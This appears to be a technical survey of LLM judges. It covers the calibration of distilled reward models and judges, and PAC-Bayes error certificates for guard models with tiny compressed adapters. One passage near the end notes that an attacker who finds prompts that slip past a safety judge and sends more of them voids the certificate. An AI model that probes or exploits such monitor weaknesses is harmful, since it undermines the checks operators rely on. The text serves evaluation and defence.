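### Whether RM-Distiller's margins are probabilities

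In what Zhou and colleagues call "Self-Calibrated Scoring," the teacher sees the worse answer's grade as a fixed reference when it grades the rewritten one. They did not measure calibration.

There are two reasons not to read the student's margins as probabilities. First, a grade difference of 1 would mean 73% confidence and a difference of 4 would mean 98%, but these values depend on an arbitrary grading scale. The same opinions graded from 1 to 100 would produce margins about ten times as large. Second, the method keeps a rewritten pair only if its grades differ by more than 3 points, which corresponds to confidence above 95%. The original pairs are not filtered this way.

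Squared loss is a problem even if the teacher's margins are calibrated, because it trains the student to average margins instead of probabilities. In the earlier example with probabilities of 95% and 15%, the margins are 2.94 and −1.73. Their average is 0.60, so the student's probability would be 65%, but the correct probability is 55%.

One of the baselines avoids this last problem. It converts the grade difference to a probability with the sigmoid and trains the student on that probability. For any single pair, this loss is minimized at the same margin as the squared loss, but it penalizes differences between high confidences only slightly. If the target margin is 6 and the student's is 3, the loss is only 0.04 above its minimum, while the squared loss is 9. The baseline's accuracy on RewardBench was 71.6% with GPT-4o and 72.5% with Qwen3-14B. Training on grade differences was slightly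 more accurate but may give worse calibration.

The teacher also has information that the student lacks. When it grades a rewritten answer, its prompt includes its own critique and the rewriting. Zhou and colleagues found that without this history, the teacher often gave the original and rewritten answers equal or nearly equal grades. The student receives only the answers but has to reproduce the larger difference between the grades the teacher gives with the history.

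### A teacher that has the solution

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, argue that this kind of mismatch makes students overconfident. They studied on-policy distillation, in which the student writes an answer and then adjusts its probability for each token towards the teacher's. In their experiments, the student and the teacher are the same model, but the teacher's prompt also contains a correct solution. Each answer ends with a stated confidence, such as 0.85, which the training treats like any other text. The teacher gives a confidence near 1 because it has the solution, and the student learns to write the same number without having it.

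Let $\mu(x)$ be the probability that the student answers question $x$ correctly, and $\mu_T(x,z)$ the probability with extra information $z$. The student cannot work out $\mu_T(x,z)$ from the question alone. The extra information also makes the teacher's answers less varied. In terms of entropy $H$, a measure of uncertainty about the answer $A$,

$$H(A\mid X,Z)=H(A\mid X)-I(A;Z\mid X),$$

where $I$ is the amount that $Z$ reveals about the answer. Because developers choose information that helps, the teacher's success rate is too high a target on average:

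$$\mathbb{E}[\mu_T(x,z)-\mu(x)]>0.$$

This argument depends on the extra information being chosen because it is helpful. Suppose the student gets 40% of some type of question right. If the extra information only revealed whether an answer was right, the teacher's confidence would be 100% in 40% of cases and 0% in the rest, and a student that learned the average, 40%, would be calibrated. If the extra information is always a correct solution, the teacher's confidence is always 100%, so a student that learned the average would be 100% confident while getting only 40% right.

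The training loss, a reverse KL divergence, may add to the problem because it heavily penalises the student for outputs to which the teacher assigns low probability, including expressions of doubt.

### Confidence before and after distillation

Zhang and colleagues tested two forms of this training on chemistry questions and on a task where the model must call the right software tool. SDFT adds a solution from the dataset to the teacher's prompt, while SDPO adds one of the model's own successful attempts. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, including those for CaOPD, their proposed fix.

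| Training | Chemistry: accuracy | Chemistry: mean confidence | Chemistry: ECE | Tools: accuracy | Tools: mean confidence | Tools: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0% | 89.7% | 58.7% | 64.7% | 97.1% | 32.4% |
| SDFT | 49.1% | 97.2% | 48.6% | 67.6% | 99.6% | 32.1% |
| SDFT with CaOPD | 50.0% | 38.2% | 26.6% | 70.6% | 69.9% | 22.8% |
| SDPO | 80.6% | 93.5% | 15.7% | 66.2% | 97.3% | 29.8% |
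| SDPO with CaOPD | 80.3% | 77.0% | 14.1% | 70.9% | 65.2% | 13.3% |

(For SDPO on tools, the ECE is lower than the 31.1-point gap between confidence and accuracy. This is impossible on a single set of answers, so the figures may come from different runs.)

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, distillation reduced overconfidence on the tasks used for training, although they conclude that it makes overconfidence worse. Average confidence rose, as predicted, but accuracy rose by more, so both ECE and the signed gap between confidence and accuracy fell. The same happened with a second model, Olmo-3-7B, on both tasks and with both forms of training.

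Distillation sometimes made confidence less informative. Zhang and colleagues measured how often a correct answer had higher confidence than a wrong one, with no credit for ties. On the tool task, SDFT reduced this rate from 39.6% of pairs to 8.5% for Qwen, probably because most answers had the same confidence near 100%. But the rate fell in only two of the four SDFT comparisons, and it rose in all four SDPO comparisons.

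The evidence for this argument is stronger on unfamiliar material. After SDFT training on tools alone, Olmo's accuracy on chemistry fell slightly, from 33.8% to 32.9%, but its average confidence rose from 83.1% to 90.3% and its ECE from 49.2% to 57.4%. Qwen's ECE rose by only about a point. A distilled judge could have the same problem with texts unlike its training data, though Zhang and colleagues did not test judges.

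### Teaching the student its own success rate

CaOPD replaces the teacher's confidence with the student's own success rate. The student answers each training question eight times without seeing the solution, and a checker counts the correct answers. If three are right, the target confidence is 0.375. This number replaces the confidence at the end of the student's answer and in the teacher's prompt. Distillation then runs as usual, so the student still learns its reasoning from the teacher.

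CaOPD reduced ECE in all eight comparisons without much change in accuracy, but calibration was still poor in several of them. With SDFT on chemistry, Qwen's average confidence was 12 points below its accuracy, but its ECE was 26.6%, so its confidence must have been too high at some levels and too low at others. When the training covered only tools, CaOPD reduced Qwen's ECE on chemistry from 59.9% to 35.8%. The share of pairs in which the correct answer had higher confidence than the wrong one barely changed, at 34.8% with CaOPD and 35.3% without it. In this test, CaOPD mainly lowered confidence, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as teaching a general skill of judging one's own uncertainty.

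Training on tools first and chemistry afterwards worked much better, with an ECE of 12.6%, compared with 51.3% for SDFT alone.

If no checker is available, the target can be the share of the student's answers that agree with the teacher's. With SDFT, this worked almost as well as using a checker, giving an ECE of 27.1% on chemistry and 24.0% on tools.

A developer with labelled comparisons could apply the same idea to a judge by running it eight times on each comparison and using the share of correct verdicts as the target. Unlike agreement between runs, this target would be low when the judge is consistently wrong.

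### Taking labels from the teacher's hidden states

In *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes*, Brown and Russell (2026) correct the teacher's probabilities before the student receives them. They train a small network, called a probe, to predict the correct answer from the teacher's hidden states, much like the probes that estimate a judge's confidence. The student learns from the probe's probabilities and, with less weight, from the correct answers.

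One distillation study compared average confidence with accuracy on AQuA-RAT, a set of algebra problems with five answer options each. The teacher was Qwen2.5-7B, and the student was DeBERTa-v3-base, which has 86 million parameters.

| Model | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Signed gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 74.5% | 44.7% | +29.8 |
| Student trained on the teacher's probabilities | 48% | 26.6% | +21 |
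| Probe | 52% | 50.3% | +2 |
| Student trained on the probe's probabilities | 35.5% | 29.4% | +6 |

The ordinary student inherited much of the teacher's overconfidence, though its average confidence was far lower. It probably could not predict which option the teacher would favour and so spread its probability over several.

Brown and Russell call the probe and its student well calibrated, but report only averages and no ECE. Guessing gets 20% of these questions right, so a student with 29.4% accuracy has learned little, and it could close the gap between average confidence and accuracy by assigning about 29% to its top option every time. The probe was also trained with the correct answers. Fitting a temperature to the teacher on the same answers might have removed much of the overconfidence too, but the calibration test does not include that comparison.

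Of the two repairs, the probe requires access to the teacher's hidden states, while CaOPD requires repeated answers from the student and a way to check them.

### Judges distilled from DeepSeek-R1

The JudgeBench study of 14 judges includes two distilled models. DeepSeek made them by training Qwen and Llama models on text written by DeepSeek-R1, to teach them to reason rather than specifically to judge. Tian and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-R1-0528, a later version of the teacher model.

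| Judge | Accuracy, stated percentage | ECE, stated percentage | Accuracy, ten runs | ECE, ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 76.9% | 12.1% | 85.4% | 7.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 65.7% | 27.3% | 67.7% | 18.1% |
| R1-Distill-Llama | 59.7% | 31.0% | 71.7% | 15.1% |

If all of the calibration error is overconfidence, the average stated confidence was 89% for DeepSeek-R1, 93% for the distilled Qwen and 91% for the distilled Llama. The distilled models were at least as confident as DeepSeek-R1 but 11 to 17 points less accurate, which would be expected if they had learned its confidence better than its skill. Another possible explanation is that the models they started from may already have been overconfident.

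Llama-3.3-70B, which was not distilled from R1, had an accuracy of 42.0% and an ECE of 47.4% in the same test. That implies an average confidence of about 89%, close to the distilled Llama's. Tian and colleagues do not give that model's size. If it was the 70-billion-parameter version, which DeepSeek built from Llama-3.3-70B, distillation raised accuracy by 18 points and hardly changed confidence. Zhang and colleagues' students changed in a similar way on the tasks they were trained for.

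Both students had a much lower ECE when their confidence was measured by agreement over ten runs rather than by their stated percentages. For the distilled Llama, most of the improvement came from accuracy, which rose by 12 points when the majority of the ten runs decided the verdict. For the distilled Qwen, the improvement came mainly from lower confidence.

Tian and colleagues' TH-Score results allow a rough comparison of confidence in right and wrong verdicts, though the paper does not report average confidence separately for each. TH-Score uses only verdicts with confidence above 90% or below 10%, and nearly all of these were probably above 90%. For the distilled Llama, about 60 of its 141 errors (43%) and 71% of its correct verdicts were in these ranges. For DeepSeek-R1, about 22 of its 81 errors (27%) and 81% of its correct verdicts were. If the paper's figures for DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B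 are swapped, DeepSeek-R1's shares would be about 33% and 72%. Either way, the distilled judge made more than twice as many confident errors on the same 350 pairs.

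## Guarantees for safety judges with compressed adaptations

Studies measure judges' error rates and calibration errors on particular test sets, but Lamb and colleagues use a guard model's training cases to prove an upper limit on its error on new cases. The proof requires them to compress the adapter, which is the small addition to the weights that fine-tuning produces. They leave the underlying guard model unchanged, so the compression doesn't make the judge faster.

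### Why a short description limits overfitting

Suppose a million judges guess at random on 20 cases. Each has about a one in a million chance of getting all 20 right, so there is more than a 60% chance that at least one of them does. A developer who picks that judge sees a training error of zero, but its error on new cases is 50%. With 1,000 cases, the best of the million judges would probably get fewer than 60% right.

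It takes 20 bits to specify one judge out of a million. A developer who needs fewer bits to specify the chosen judge had fewer judges to choose from, so the chosen judge is less likely to have performed best by luck.

The description length is the number of bits needed to rebuild the fine-tuned judge from what was fixed before anyone saw the training cases. This includes the original guard model, so its billions of weights add nothing to the length. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) obtained the first informative limits of this kind for language models, on how well they predict text. In that paper, the descriptions of ordinary LoRA adapters were too long to give a useful limit on how often the model's top prediction is wrong. Guard models had the same problem. Their LoRA adapters trained on BeaverTails took 0.8 to 28 million bits, and the proven limit on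 the error rate was 100%.

### From 576 bits to 80

Lamb and colleagues used a much smaller adapter, TinyLoRA, from Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. It changes a weight matrix $W_0$ to

$$W = W_0 + U\Sigma\Bigl(\sum_{i=1}^{u} v_i P_i\Bigr)V^\top,$$

where $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ come from a standard decomposition of $W_0$ and the matrices $P_i$ are random but fixed. Training adjusts only the numbers $v_i$, and all the matrices in a layer can share them. With $u=1$, each layer has a single trained number, which sets the size and direction of a fixed random change.

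Llama-Guard-3-8B has 32 layers, so its smallest adapter consists of 32 numbers. Each number can only be −1, 0 or +1 times a scale and takes up 2 bits, for a total of 64 bits. If every layer has its own 16-bit scale, the scales take up another 512 bits. LoRA-GT, which Lamb and colleagues introduce, uses one scale for all layers, reducing the total from 576 bits to 80.

A complete description needs a few more bits to record the random seed, whether the file was compressed further, and which of several tested settings the developer selected.

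### The bound

With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the training cases, the judge's error rate on new cases, $R$, satisfies

$$R \le \inf_{\lambda>0}\ \frac{1-\exp\!\left(-\dfrac{\lambda \hat R + K + \log\frac{2+\sqrt{2n}}{\delta}}{n}\right)}{1-e^{-\lambda/n}}.$$

Here $\hat R$ is the error rate on the training cases, $n$ is the number of those cases, and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails, set to 5% throughout the study. $K$ is the penalty for the description's length, and $\inf$ means taking the lowest value over all positive $\lambda$. Choosing $\lambda$ after seeing the data would normally invalidate a guarantee, but Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2023), in *More PAC-Bayes bounds*, proved that this one holds for all values of $\lambda$ at once. It also holds for every judge in the family at once, so it doesn't matter how the developer found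 the adapter.

To calculate $K$, the description must also state its own length, so that a decoder knows where it ends. A description of $L$ bits then takes

$$L' = L+\lfloor\log_2 L\rfloor+2\bigl\lfloor\log_2(\lfloor\log_2 L\rfloor+1)\bigr\rfloor+1$$

bits, where $\lfloor\cdot\rfloor$ means rounding down, and $K = L'\log 2$. For $L=80$, this gives $80+6+4+1=91$ bits and $K=63.1$.

Suppose the 80-bit adapter was trained on 1,344 cases, the number in the study's OpenAI Moderation training set, and is wrong on 13% of them. The last term in the exponent is $\log(53.8/0.05)=6.98$. Adding $K$ and dividing by $n$ gives 0.0521. The best $\lambda$ is about $0.87n$, so the limit is

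$$\frac{1-e^{-(0.87\times 0.13+0.0521)}}{1-e^{-0.87}} = \frac{0.152}{0.581} \approx 26.2\%.$$

With 576 bits and the same training error, the limit would be about 50%, no better than guessing. The published figure for this model and dataset, 25.9%, includes the extra bits for the seed and settings, so the actual training error was probably slightly below 13%.

### Certified and measured error

The study covers five guard models and four datasets. Each cell in the first table gives the LoRA-GT judges' error rate on separate test cases, followed by the certified limit.

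| Guard model | Egida (792 training cases) | OpenAI Moderation (1,344) | Aegis (28,984) | BeaverTails (300,567) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 16.8% / 36.7% | 15.8% / 25.8% | 17.7% / 18.6% | 16.8% / 17.4% |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 17.3% / 36.1% | 14.9% / 29.8% | 13.9% / 22.7% | 16.5% / 17.4% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 15.8% / 36.0% | 14.3% / 26.5% | 15.1% / 17.8% | 16.2% / 16.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 20.4% / 39.5% | 20.2% / 30.5% | 28.2% / 32.2% | 21.3% / 22.6% |
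| Llama Guard 3 8B | 14.3% / 38.2% | 13.4% / 25.9% | 17.6% / 23.5% | 18.2% / 20.0% |

The same bound works for any loss between 0 and 1, including the Brier score of the judge's probability for "unsafe":

| Guard model | Egida | OpenAI Moderation | Aegis | BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 0.125 / 0.307 | 0.112 / 0.217 | 0.120 / 0.142 | 0.122 / 0.129 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 0.140 / 0.337 | 0.109 / 0.267 | 0.121 / 0.189 | 0.129 / 0.146 |
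| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.132 / 0.320 | 0.110 / 0.236 | 0.118 / 0.148 | 0.131 / 0.138 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.141 / 0.314 | 0.142 / 0.240 | 0.182 / 0.224 | 0.147 / 0.160 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.118 / 0.322 | 0.104 / 0.220 | 0.123 / 0.183 | 0.128 / 0.145 |

All 40 measured values are below their limits. The limits on error rate exceed the measured rates by 19 to 24 points on Egida and by less than 2 points on BeaverTails. The gap is smaller on BeaverTails because the penalty for the description is divided by the number of cases, and BeaverTails has more of them. The size of the guard model matters little. On BeaverTails, the limits for the 0.6-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3Guard differ by half a point.

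Judges with these guarantees are less accurate, though Lamb and colleagues describe the loss as generally small. On Egida, the LoRA-GT judges' error rates were 3 to 9 percentage points higher than those of ordinary LoRA judges. On Aegis, Llama Guard 3 1B was wrong on 28.2% of cases with LoRA-GT and 11.8% with LoRA. The study reports the LoRA version that did best on the test cases, which slightly favours LoRA. Most of the loss appeared before quantisation, so it comes from training so few numbers. The training method may also contribute. Morris and colleagues got good results from tiny adapters only with reinforcement learning, and supervised fine-tuning, which Lamb and colleagues used, needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger. Morris and colleagues used mathematics problems, so the comparison with guard models is indirect.

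### When fewer bits stop helping

Coarser rounding shortens the description but can raise the training error. Averaged over 60 adapters, rounding to 2 bits raised the training error by 6.5 points and rounding to 4 bits raised it by 0.4. If the scale had been just large enough to fit the largest number, any number less than a third as large would have become zero, and the 2-bit increase would have been 12.5 points. LoRA-GT therefore tries smaller scales and accepts some error on the largest numbers.

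On average, the upper limit on the error rate was lower with 2 bits for Egida and OpenAI Moderation, and with 4 bits for Aegis and BeaverTails. This is because, in the formula, saving bits offsets more training error when there are fewer cases. Going from 4 bits to 2 saves 64 bits for the 32-number adapter. If the 4-bit judge has a training error of 13%, this offsets up to 3.7 extra points of training error with 1,344 cases, but only 0.2 points with 300,567. An adapter with four numbers per layer saves 256 bits, which offsets up to 8.8 points with 1,344 cases and 0.5 points with 300,567.

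The turning point therefore depends on the amount of data and the size of the adapter. There are exceptions, such as Qwen3Guard 8B on BeaverTails, where a 2-bit adapter gave the best limit.

These results don't measure how 4-bit storage would affect a whole guard model. The rounding applies to at most 144 trained numbers and none of the underlying model's billions of weights.

### Whether the Brier certificate covers calibration

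Lamb and colleagues present the Brier limits as guarantees of calibration as well as accuracy. This is true in a weak sense. The squared calibration error is one of the two non-negative parts of the Brier score, so a limit on the score also limits the error. The ECE therefore cannot exceed the square root of the Brier score. *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond* (Gruber and Buettner, 2022) proves a general version of this for several kinds of calibration error.

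The limits are loose. The lowest certified Brier score, 0.129, guarantees only that the ECE is below 36%, and the highest, 0.337, that it is below 58%. Guard models without a certificate often have a measured ECE of 9% to 14%. A judge that always answers 50% has a Brier score of 0.25. The limits on Egida are all above 0.30, so a judge could meet them and still have a worse Brier score than that.

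The Brier score also does not distinguish confident errors from doubt when correct. These three invented judges each have the same confidence in every verdict:

| Accuracy | Confidence | Brier score | ECE | Errors with over 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 100% | 0.12 | 12% | 12% |
| 86% | 86% | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |
| 100% | 65.4% | 0.12 | 34.6% | 0 |

All three judges would meet the same Brier certificate, but an operator who accepts verdicts above 90% confidence would let through every error from the first judge and none from the other two.

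The Brier certificate limits confident errors only slightly more tightly than the same judge's certificate for errors of any kind. A wrong verdict with more than 90% confidence adds at least 0.81 to the Brier sum, so a score of at most 0.129 means that at most 16% of all verdicts are confident errors. The certified limit for all errors is 17.4%. Certifying confident errors directly would be better. The bound allows a loss that is 1 for a wrong verdict above 90% confidence and 0 otherwise, but Lamb and colleagues do not report results for it.

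### Which cases the certificate covers

The proof assumes that the training cases and the cases the judge is later used on are independent draws from one distribution. That distribution depends on the users' prompts and on the model that writes the responses, including its system prompt and sampling settings. The cases can include jailbreaks, and Egida consists of them, but jailbreaks must be as common and of the same kinds in use as in training. An attacker who learns which prompts get past the judge and sends more of them violates the assumption.

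The strongest certificates, which are on BeaverTails, apply to responses from Alpaca-7B, and the Aegis certificates apply to responses from Mistral-7B-v0.1. An operator who uses the judge on a newer model's responses has no guarantee. Liu and colleagues found that WildGuard's calibration error varied fourfold depending on which model wrote the response.

Egida mixes responses from ten models, and its certificate applies only to the mixture. If each model wrote a tenth of the responses, a judge could be wrong on every response from one model and still have an overall error rate of 10%.

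The underlying guard model must also have been fixed without using the training cases. Lamb and colleagues do not know of any of the guard models being trained on these datasets, but that does not rule it out.

A certificate for a 16-bit guard model does not cover a 4-bit copy, because the copy's decisions may differ. An operator could instead quantise the guard model first, then train and certify an adapter on top of it. The rounded weights would add nothing to the bit count, again provided that the quantiser's sample data did not include the certification cases.

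Any change in the distribution requires a new certificate. For an existing adapter, this takes one pass over newly labelled cases.

### Comparison with held-out cases

The usual way to get a guarantee is to keep some labelled cases out of training and count the judge's errors on them. If the judge is wrong on a share $q$ of $n$ held-out cases, the Chernoff bound, as stated by Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2021), in *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, limits the true error rate $p$ to values with

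$$q\log\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}\le\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

This formula contains no description length, so the judge can be as complex as the developer likes. The study's adapters were chosen without using its test cases, so those cases can serve as the held-out data. The last column of this table applies the formula to the published test results for Llama Guard 3 8B with LoRA-GT.

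| Dataset | Test cases | Measured error | Certificate from training cases | Limit from test cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 196 | 14.3% | 38.2% | 21.1% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 336 | 13.4% | 25.9% | 18.4% |
| Aegis | 1,925 | 17.6% | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| BeaverTails | 33,396 | 18.2% | 20.0% | 18.7% |

The limit calculated from test cases is lower on all four datasets, and much lower on the two small ones. This method could also give a useful limit for an ordinary LoRA judge, so the developer wouldn't have to give up that judge's accuracy.

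Lamb and colleagues argue for their method on the grounds that holding out cases leaves fewer for training, which hurts most when labels are scarce. They compared their certificates with held-out bounds, varying the share of training cases held out. On Egida, their certificates were up to 27 points lower when the held-out share was very small, but the smallest share they tried, 0.1%, is less than one of Egida's 792 cases. The held-out bounds became lower at a share of about 10% on Egida and OpenAI Moderation and about 1% on Aegis. Foong and colleagues had found something similar on artificial problems with 30 to 60 cases, where the tightest held-out bounds were tighter than the PAC-Bayes bounds (the family that includes this certificate).

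The adapter with the lowest certificate is also not always the most accurate judge. For Llama Guard 3 1B on Egida, the adapter with the lowest certificate (39.4%) had a test error of 20.4%. Choosing by error on a held-out tenth of the cases led to a longer adapter with a higher certificate (56.8%) but a lower test error of 16.8%.
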